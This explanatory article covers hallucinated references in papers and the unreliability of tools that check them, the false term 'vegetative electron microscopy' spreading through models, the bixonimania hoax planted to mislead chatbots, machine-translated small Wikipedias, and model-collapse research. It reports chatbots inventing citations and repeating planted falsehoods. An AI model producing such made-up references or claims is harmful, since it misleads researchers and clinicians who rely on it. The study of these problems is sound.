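For the second audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files. He did not treat a failed lookup as proof that a work did not exist, and he judged the unresolved cases by hand. He found 13 invented references among the 9,012 he could check, or 0.14%. So the first audit had raised 939 false alarms and missed every invented reference.

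Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine had the real work's arXiv number. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine. Such a reference can also pass a title check if its title is only slightly altered, so Zhao's method probably misses some.

False alarms matter so much because invented references are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 references do not exist, and a tool catches all 30 but also flags 1% of the real ones. It raises about 100 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the references it flags are invented. Similarly, GhostCite reports that 29% of its flagged citations turned out to be invalid.

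Current tools may flag far more than 1%. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33, then tried five of the tools on all 104.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

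Even the most cautious tool flagged 28% of the sound references and missed almost half of the bad ones. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. Some of the problems were wrong DOIs or venues, which are less serious than citing a paper that does not exist. Russinovich's team built RefChecker, but the false alarms in this test don't carry over directly to the team's audit, which ignored small discrepancies.

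Chatbots are also unreliable for checking references. The Decoder reports that in tests of a tool called CiteAudit, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 caught many invented references but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones.

Some correct references look wrong because the publisher's database contains errors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for bad references in papers on computing education. They inspected 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the printed paper, but the publisher's copy of it had lost or changed something. Later, they searched by hand for 464 candidates and confirmed 30 as hallucinated. An editor who had rejected papers because of the software's list would have been wrong in most cases.

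### Real papers that do not support the claim

These audits all check whether a cited work exists, but none measures how often a real work fails to support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues say such unfaithful citations are more common than nonexistent references and harder to detect, but they give no rate. The belief that unfaithful citations are the larger problem is widely held and quite likely true, but it is not yet based on a count.

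An auditor can check that a cited work exists by searching a database for its title, but checking that it supports a claim requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall. A sentence can contain several claims, so the auditor then has to work out which one the citation is meant to support, find the relevant passage and judge whether it matches. Support is often a matter of degree. For example, a trial in adults gives some support to a statement about patients in general, but two experts may disagree about whether it gives enough.

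A language model could do this reading at scale, but it may make the same errors as the model that supplied the citation, for example if both rely on the abstract.

Zhao's subtraction could help here in principle, because human authors have always made this kind of error. Denny and colleagues mention an older analysis that found inaccurate descriptions of sources in some computing education papers. Measuring what AI has added would require a large sample of citations from before 2023 and another from today, both checked for accuracy. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit had picked "low-hanging fruit". In his view, inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem, and researchers are far from being able to detect them.

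### Rejections, bans and corrections

AI conferences have responded with desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper before it completes peer review. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, desk-rejected 2026 submissions with hallucinated references, which it treats as a violation of its code of ethics. ACL also rejected submissions in which its reviewers had found citations to nonexistent works.

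Reviewers can miss nonexistent references. When ACL's organisers checked the final versions of papers they had already accepted for 2026, they found more than 100 that cited nonexistent literature. The NeurIPS board said it had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, according to *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The detection company GPTZero then reported 100 hallucinated citations in papers the conference had accepted.

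Most reviewers do not look for nonexistent references. In the GhostCite team's survey of researchers, 23 of the 30 reviewers who answered said they do not check references thoroughly. Four fifths had never suspected a false reference in a submission. A typical paper has about 40 references, so shallow checking is understandable.

Software can do the first pass cheaply. Russinovich's team spent about four cents per paper in one large scan, so covering as many papers as the *Lancet* audit would cost about $100,000. Confirming the results takes much more labor. Sixteen people spent a month on 2,530 references, or about eight references per person per working day. A conference that desk-rejects papers needs this step because rejecting them automatically would punish many authors for the software's errors.

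Authors could do much of the confirming themselves. A journal can send back the flagged references and ask for a link or a copy of each work, which is quick for anyone who has read the work. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with doubtful references back to their authors. It usually rejects a submission if doubtful references make up more than a small proportion of the citations or seriously affect the manuscript's integrity. PLOS was still exploring options for screening all its journals.

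arXiv has chosen to punish authors. It now imposes a one-year ban for posting language model output that the authors have plainly not checked, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Nobody has yet shown whether the ban reduces the number of false references. Zhao's arXiv data stop in August 2025, so the 78.8% says nothing about it. A fair test would compare submissions before and after the ban, and would have to include rejected manuscripts, since authors may simply take their papers elsewhere.

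When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. They had acted on the other 45 or so, but the published accounts don't include how many they corrected and how many they retracted. Many of the papers were only months old, and some publishers may not have known about the problem. Topaz gave the same percentage in a later interview with ThePrint, apparently repeating the February figure rather than reporting a new count.

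Editors disagree about what should happen to these papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary beside the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this would make other authors more careful. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on the citation's role in supporting the study's results. Topaz similarly would retract a paper if the false references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones, which he believes are often honest mistakes.

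The case for judging papers individually is stronger if the aim is to protect later work. Removing an incidental reference from a sound clinical trial does not harm readers, while retracting the trial would take good evidence out of use. But an editor has to read the paper to know which references matter, and 18 of the 30 references in one article that Topaz's team examined did not exist. According to the University of Eastern Finland, other articles have already cited some of the nonexistent works, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Correcting the first paper leaves those reviews unchanged unless someone traces the reference to them and corrects them too.

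## False terms that passed from documents into models and back into papers

False technical terms are harder for auditors to catch than nonexistent references, because databases list most existing works but no database lists every valid term. The best-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory method but does not exist. The real method is scanning electron microscopy, which makes an image of a surface by sweeping a beam of electrons across it.

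A Russian chemist noticed the false term in a 2022 paper on waste water and commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched Google Scholar and found more cases, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025). *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) counted 22 papers containing the term by April 2025.

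### Two mistakes that produced the same phrase

The phrase seems to have arisen twice, first when somebody digitised old issues of the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. In a two-column article from 1959, the word "vegetative" in the left column is directly beside "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads across the page instead of down each column joins them into "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues found this fault in two of the journal's papers from the 1950s. This link is well documented because anyone can compare the printed page with the digitised text.

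The second origin is probably a slip in Persian. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot, since the letter for *b* in the middle of a word has one dot below it and the letter for *y* has two. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the false term in their English captions and abstracts. Nobody has published the Persian drafts, so the mistranslation is an inference, but there is good evidence for it. Most of the papers that Magazinov found had authors from Iran. A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, points out that many of the papers put "SEM", the usual abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy, right beside the false term. A mistranslation would explain why the phrase keeps appearing where "scanning electron microscopy" belongs, which a scanning fault in an article about bacteria would not.

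OpenAI released GPT-3, the first model known to produce the phrase, in 2020, so the phrase in the 2017 and 2019 papers can't have come from that model. Older translation software is a possible source.

The two mistakes were unrelated, but one may have seemed to confirm the other. A Google search for the phrase brings up the 1959 article, so a translator who doubted the wording could have looked it up, seen a match in a real journal and kept it. Commenters on Language Hat suggest something like this, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

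### What the completion tests show

Snoswell's team, at Queensland University of Technology, tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving each one a snippet from the 1950s papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently continued with the false term. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it, but two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. In one test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

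This is strong evidence that GPT-3 had learnt from the badly digitised text or from something that quoted it, but weaker evidence that it would use the phrase in ordinary writing, because the prompts came from the documents that contain the error. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data held a million sentences with "scanning electron microscopy" and 20 with the false term. When describing a laboratory method, a model that reproduced those proportions would write the false term about once for every 50,000 uses of the correct one. But given the opening of a sentence from the 1959 article, it might produce the false term nearly every time, because the merged line could be the only continuation in its training data. The published account gives no results for prompts unrelated to the old papers.

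The claim that the phrase came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is also an inference. Snoswell and colleagues call it the "most likely" source after comparing what is known about the training data of different models. OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the archive's share of GPT-3's training data at over 80%. GPT-2 and BERT were trained on other collections.

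The comparison doesn't account for model size. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the same text without memorising it. GPT-3's training data also included books and Wikipedia. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that the team "seemingly" proved Magazinov right by looking into GPT-3's training data, but OpenAI never released that data, so the team had to rely on descriptions of it.

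A more direct check would be to look for the false term in Common Crawl's snapshots from before 2020. The archive grows by about 20 terabytes a month, too much to search in full, so the contamination report used a search engine to find pages containing an exact piece of text, limited to the years in which each model's data was collected. The same method could find pages containing the false term, which could then be looked up in the snapshots. Even a match would not prove that OpenAI trained on the page, because it filtered the archive first.

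The last link, from the models back into published papers, has the least support. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, when language models were also spreading, but nobody has shown that any particular paper got it from a model. The authors' nationality is a reason to doubt that models were the main source, because people all over the world use them and the phrase should then turn up in papers from many countries.

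A model could still have helped spread the error. An author might ask a chatbot to translate or polish a Persian draft with the misplaced dot, and a model trained on text containing the phrase might not correct it. Researchers could easily test this by giving several models Persian sentences about electron microscopy, with and without the typing error, and counting how often each one writes "vegetative" or corrects the error. The phrase may also have spread through copying between papers. Magazinov suspected that a network of fraudsters had reused the same text.

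### How publishers responded

Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024. It gave several reasons, including compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases", so the false term was only part of the reason. The paper also matched an advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered authorship for sale. MDPI, another publisher, kept a different paper and changed the term to "scanning electron microscopy".

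Elsevier at first defended the phrase. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief considered it a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The phrase appears in a sentence summarising a 2011 study of cellulose made by bacteria from date syrup. According to a commenter on Language Hat, that study used scanning electron microscopy. The editor could have settled the matter by looking up the study instead of asking whether the words could make sense. Elsevier had issued a correction by April 2025.

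The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that scans 130 million articles a week for suspicious wording, now checks for the phrase. This should catch most new cases, but the program can only look for phrases that somebody has already reported.

No published tests of the phrase seem to cover models released since Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, both from 2024. Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the term may now be permanently embedded in AI systems, but tests of models from a single period can't establish that. Much of the web text about the phrase now explains that it is nonsense, and newer models have probably learnt from that text too. A new test should therefore include direct questions about the method and requests to write about microscopy, as well as snippets from the old papers. A model could easily complete the 1959 sentence with the false term and still explain, when asked, that no such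 technique exists.

### A made-up disease that chatbots may have found by searching

An error can also reach a chatbot's answer without being in the model's training data. Many chatbots search the web, put the text of the pages they find into the prompt and write an answer from it. One false page may be enough to put the error in the answer if the search returns it.

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania. Its supposed causes were staring at screens for too long and rubbing one's eyes too much, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server. The papers contained plain hints that they were a hoax, including a lead author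 named Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates as "lying loser", and a title with words to the effect of "A Real B.S. Design".

Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots might have suggested bixonimania to people who asked about sore, itchy eyes after long hours at a screen. Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also cited the bixonimania preprints as genuine in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which later retracted it. It is unclear whether the three found the preprints themselves or got them from a chatbot. The preprint server has since taken both preprints down.

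It is also unclear whether the chatbots learnt about bixonimania in training or found it by searching. Osmanovic Thunström told *Scientific American* that she had not expected preprints to be "weighed into the database as seriously" as they were, which could describe either route. Asking each chatbot the same question with web search on and off would have been the simplest way to find out. The timing of the answers would also help, because a model that finished training before early 2024 could only have found the disease through a search.

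Another case points more clearly to search results as the source of the error. Google's AI once recommended putting glue on pizza, and 404 Media traced the advice to a joke on Reddit. The advice appeared in a feature that summarizes Google's search results, so the model could have read the joke just before answering, although Freethink presents the error as a problem with training data.

Bixonimania was an unusually easy lie to spread because the team had made up the word. Nobody else had written about the disease, so a search for the name could return only the team's own posts and whatever repeated them. A false claim about a well-known condition such as asthma would have been outnumbered by thousands of reliable pages.

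### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Languages with little text online also have a shortage of competing pages, and for them the shortage affects training as well as search. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and for some of them it provides much of the text available for training models. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that machine translation has swamped many of the smaller editions. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences included machine-translated passages.

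The Greenlandic Wikipedia is an extreme case. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them seem to have contributed to the edition over two decades. People who did not speak the language had published virtually all the articles, and some had apparently pasted in machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the edition and has studied Greenlandic, deleted much of this material but had almost no native speakers to help him write replacements. Supporters of closing the edition argued that translation tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. They recommended moving whatever was worth keeping to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new editions.

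The worry is that errors will pass from one translation program to the next. A program makes mistakes in Greenlandic, somebody publishes its output as an encyclopedia article, and a developer trains the next program on that article. Bad text can make up a large share of the training data. If Wikipedia supplied half of the text available in a language, and half of its articles were uncorrected machine translations, a quarter of the training data would be machine output. These proportions are invented, but the second is in line with the estimates for the African editions. In English, a few thousand bad articles would make up a very small share.

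So far, researchers have argued that these errors affect models but have not measured the effect. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, has warned for years that poor Wikipedia editions will show up in AI models, and he finds it "hard to imagine" that there will be no consequences. He may well be right, but the estimates for the African and Inuktitut editions cover only the articles. To measure the effect on models, a team could train two small translation models on the same data, except that one set would omit the machine-translated articles, and ask native speakers to compare the results. The team would have to account for the difference in size between the two sets, since even flawed articles might improve a model when a language has so little text.

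An easier approach would build on the research into "vegetative electron microscopy". Editors could identify terms that exist only because a translation program produced them, then check whether newer models use them. These terms would help trace how errors spread, much as repeated misprints help trace copied references.

### Errors in weights and errors in search results

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text better. Each time the model trains on a sentence, it becomes slightly more likely to produce that sentence. The weights don't store the sentence as a separate entry or record where it came from, whereas an error in a search system stays in a document that can be located.

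A single page can be enough for search, but nobody knows how many copies of the false microscopy term were in GPT-3's training data. The known sources from before 2020 are the two digitised papers and the two Iranian ones, though several websites may have hosted each of them. If there were no other sources, these four papers were enough for the model to complete the old sentences. The number of copies needed to change the model's ordinary writing depends on how much correct text there is on the same subject. A few might be enough for an invented disease or a word in Greenlandic, but probably not for the name of a common laboratory method.

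A false term is harder to remove from a model's weights than from search results. To correct an answer based on search, someone can delete the page it came from, label the page as false, or program the search engine to skip it. To correct a model, a developer can train a new one without the bad documents, which is expensive, or train the existing one further until it stops producing the error. Further training may only hide the error, so that it comes back with a different prompt. A developer can also block the phrase in the model's output, but then the model can't explain why the phrase is wrong.

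Filtering the training data causes a similar problem. Snoswell and colleagues note that a simple keyword filter would remove legitimate uses of the term, including their own article about it. The next model would have learnt neither the error nor the correction, and might accept the term from a user who brought it up. A better filter would have to distinguish pages that use the phrase from pages that discuss it, and would need a record of which source was wrong. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to help with this.

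A correction can change a search-based answer as soon as the search engine indexes it. The paid version of ChatGPT identified a nonexistent paper attributed to Ben Williamson as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it. A correction reaches a model's weights only when the developer retrains the model, and people may keep using the old version long after that. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 came out more than a year after the first PubPeer comment on the false microscopy term and still produced it, but few pages had mentioned the problem by then. Models trained after the news coverage of February 2025 would be a fairer test of whether a well-publicised correction changes what a model produces.

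Shing-hon Lau, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that the slow route could do more harm in software. A model that learnt faulty code could repeat the same security flaw in every program it helped write. Even if the developer fixed the model, the flaw would remain in those programs until somebody found and repaired each one.

The two routes can also reinforce each other. A chatbot finds a false page, a user publishes the answer, and a developer later collects that publication as training data. The retracted *Cureus* article could pass its false content to a model this way if the training set includes a copy without the retraction notice. Taking down the original page does not prevent this, because developers can still train on old Common Crawl snapshots that include it.

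## Model collapse: training repeatedly on generated data

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained over generations on the output of earlier models. AI-written pages differ from human writing in their mix of words, styles and subjects. A model trained on those pages can pick up this difference as well as individual false terms, and may pass the difference on to the next model.

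*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the idea widely known. It argues that indiscriminate training on generated text irreversibly damages models, and it describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, meaning improbable cases such as rare words and unusual subjects. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

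### The experiment with Wikipedia text

The team started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, used that model to generate another dataset, and repeated the process. The published samples run to generation 9.

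Each generation's score was its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 on average after fine-tuning on the real articles.

When later generations trained on no original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. The paper doesn't explain why this series starts at 20 rather than 34. This 40% rise is substantial, but 28 is still far better than 115, so the later models kept most of what the first one learned from the real articles.

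In a second condition, the team added a random 10% of the original data to each generation's training set, and performance got only slightly worse. A little real data seems to help a lot, but these models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

The sample outputs look worse than the average scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 0 model continued with architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team suspected that repetition was causing the decline, but perplexity doubled when they penalised the models for repeating themselves.

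Shumailov's team also found that more of the text from later models consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, while a small part consisted of sequences that the first model would never have produced. So the models were losing variety while adding errors of their own.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues name three errors that can build up over generations of models. The main one is *statistical approximation error*, which arises because every dataset is finite. Suppose a word makes up one in M of the words a model generates, and the next model trains on M of those words. The chance that the word is missing from this dataset is (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, or about 37% for any large M. If it is missing and the next model trains only on this dataset, that model can't learn the word, and neither can its successors.

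Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that common words survive more rounds of training, roughly in proportion to how often they occurred in the original text.

*Functional expressivity error* arises when a model can't represent the shape of the data. If the data have two separate peaks and the model can represent only one, many of its samples will fall in the gap between them, however much data it has. Without the other two errors, this error does damage only in the first generation, because later generations of the model train on output whose shape they can already represent.

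*Functional approximation error* comes from the learning procedure, for example the way training adjusts the weights or the training objective the developer sets. It would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The statistical error is easiest to work out for a single number, such as height. Draw M values from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², where the variance measures the spread. The maximum-likelihood fit is the bell curve that makes the observed values most probable. Its mean is the sample mean x̄, and its variance is the average squared distance from x̄:

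s² = (1/M) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

On average this is too small, because x̄ lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The exact relation is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)².

The first sum on the right averages Mσ². The last term averages σ², since the variance of a mean of M values is σ²/M. That leaves (M − 1)σ², and dividing by M gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/M)σ².

Now draw M new values from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. After n rounds the expected variance is

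(1 − 1/M)ⁿ × σ².

With M = 100, about 37% is left after 100 rounds. With M = 1,000, about 90% is left.

Statisticians often divide by M − 1 instead of M, which removes the bias. The expected variance then stays the same from round to round, yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. A simpler case shows how both can be true. If the variance rose or fell by 50% each round with equal probability, its average wouldn't change, but one rise and one fall would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the starting value. After many rounds, the variance would be close to zero in nearly every run, and a few runs with enormous variances would keep the average the same.

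### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve example, each generation's data replace the earlier data, whereas new pages on the web mostly join the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing data with accumulating it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and found that accumulating avoided collapse in most of their tests.

Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T real examples whose answers include random noise. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected error is

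c = σ²d/(T − d − 1),

where σ² is now the variance of the noise.

If the data are replaced, each round adds a fresh error of the same size, so after n rounds the expected error is c × n. If they accumulate, the data from round i make up only a fraction 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise shifts the weights by only 1/i as much. Squaring gives a contribution of 1/i², and the total is

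c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, which alone might explain the advantage. To check this, Gerstgrasser's team considered a third setup in which every dataset is entirely synthetic but grows as fast as it does under accumulation. The error then grows as c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), much more slowly than under replacement but without limit.

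| Round | Replace | Replace with growing synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of c. By round 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is original, but the error is still well under twice its starting value.

The team then tested language models with 9 million to 126 million weights. They trained each one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had it write an equally large collection. They trained a new model either on that collection alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6 and a loss of 2.91 to about 18.

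| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words. At 1 it draws words according to the probabilities it has learnt, and at lower settings it picks the likely ones more often. Replacement did far more damage at 0.3, because each model's output had lost much of its variety before the next model trained on it. Shumailov's team used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so their setup was probably also harsher than ordinary sampling.

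Losses fell slightly under accumulation, but this doesn't show that the models learnt something new from synthetic stories. Later models had larger datasets and therefore more training steps, and these small models were still improving with more training. Making three passes instead of one over a smaller dataset cut the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. The growing synthetic sets are the better comparison because they gave the 9-million-weight model as much text as accumulation did. Its loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4, which suggests that keeping the original stories mattered.

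TinyStories is an odd choice of real data, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote it. It is also so simple that it has few rare words or facts to lose. The same study trained image models on photographs of faces, which contain more detail that could be lost. Under accumulation, these models' error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces they generated.

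In theory, too, accumulating data doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulate.

### A fixed training budget

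Under accumulation, the model in round 100 trains on 100 times as much data as the first model. That may become impractical if the supply of AI text grows faster than developers' computing power. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests a compromise in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. If every round adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, the pool is 1% real after 99 additions. A random sample of 10,000 examples then contains about 100 real ones.

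The team tried this in five settings, including pre-training on TinyStories and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models on a set of instructions and answers. Loss on real data rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. This evidence is experimental. When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Position*, nobody had yet proved that the loss must level off.

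For full accumulation, Kazdan's team did find an exact answer in the bell-curve example. If every round adds n samples, the expected variance settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

With n = 100, about 98% of the variance remains however many rounds follow. With n = 10, about 84% remains.

The team also tested whether adding synthetic data helps at all. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers. With about 1,000 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. Removing the synthetic data sometimes helped more than doubling the real data. The team had filtered the synthetic answers only by length, so the result is weak evidence about data that a verifier has selected.

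### Why 1% of synthetic data can count as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a conclusion that sounds much worse: larger datasets can stop improving a model even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic. The paper also studies regression, but with one mixture of real and synthetic data instead of repeated generations.

Suppose that the real data follow the weights w and the synthetic data follow slightly wrong weights, w + δ. With unlimited data, of which a share p is synthetic, the model settles on the weighted average

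(1 − p)w + p(w + δ) = w + pδ.

The squared error is then proportional to p²δ², and more data with the same mixture can't reduce it. A model trained only on real data would eventually have no error.

This floor is p² times the error of a model trained on synthetic data alone, which makes it 0.0001 times that error at 1% synthetic data and about 0.06 times at 24%. The theorem supports the claim that a small synthetic share eventually stops progress, but the remaining error may be too small to notice.

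Dohmatob's team and Gerstgrasser's team also make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from. In Gerstgrasser's example, the models that produce the synthetic data improve as the datasets grow, so all the errors shrink together. Dohmatob's team assumes a synthetic source whose error stays the same no matter how much data there is. Web pages that an old chatbot wrote in 2023 fit Dohmatob's assumption, since nobody will go back and improve them, while a developer who generates fresh data with a better model each year is closer to Gerstgrasser's.

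Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data they test the model on. This can include human writing. For example, a model meant to answer medical questions has the same error floor if part of its training text is human-written folklore. The theorem therefore describes mismatched data in general, of which AI text is one example.

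### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three are based on the model's loss on real data and require a catastrophic increase, any increase, or an increase without limit. Four are based on the model's output and require that its variance shrinks to zero, that rare cases disappear, that distinct groups vanish or blur together, or that it includes things the real data never contained. The eighth is that extra data improves a model less than the usual trend predicts.

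Two teams can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment on generated faces, a standard error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this increase collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

The *Nature* paper contains a similar mixture. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the term covers the strange new sequences that later generations produced, but not if it requires perplexity to grow without limit. They also re-examined the paper's bell-curve theorem, under which the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. That growth comes from the mean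 drifting away, while the shrinking variance, which most readers would take to be the problem, adds only a limited amount.

Schaeffer's team expects no catastrophic or unlimited rise in loss as long as developers train on old and new data together. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't tell how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser and Kazdan papers, so the three papers aren't independent judgements. But the formulas are easy to check, and the central criticism of the early experiments is sound, because they discarded old data that in practice remains available after a model is trained.

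One of their arguments is weaker than it looks because it addresses only total collapse. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of rounds before only one word is left grows with the size of the dataset. They calculate that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But Suresh and colleagues tie a word's survival to how often it occurred, so a word that occurred once may disappear in the first few rounds whether the dataset has a million words or a quadrillion. Under these assumptions, an obscure fact could be lost early even though total collapse is remote.

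### How much of the web is AI text

Researchers chose the mixtures used in the experiments. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of the actual mixture on the web. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the archive from which GPT-3 may have learned the false microscopy term. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

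AI detectors make many mistakes, and the team corrected for them. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly all the ones a detector flags are false alarms. The main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The team estimated how much AI text the detectors miss by running them on texts of known origin.

A simplified version of the correction works as follows. Let s be the share of AI pages that a detector catches, a the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, and θ the true share of AI pages. The detector then flags a share

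f = sθ + a(1 − θ), so θ = (f − a)/(s − a).

If the detector flags 72.5% of AI-generated pages (s), 4.5% of human-written pages (a) and 25% of all pages, the true share of AI-generated pages is about 30%. The full model combines two detectors for English and lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

| Pages | Estimated share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
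| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% |

The figure for other languages is the least certain. The detector caught only 36% of the AI text in the non-English test collection. That collection used text from 2023 models and left out major languages such as French, Spanish and Japanese.

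Sites with few links from important sites account for nearly four fifths of the growth, so a developer who favours well-linked sites would collect less AI text than the average suggests. The study also counts pages instead of words, and it counts a page the same whether a chatbot tidied up a person's grammar or wrote the whole text. So the study's figure of 24% of pages doesn't mean that 24% of training data is synthetic.

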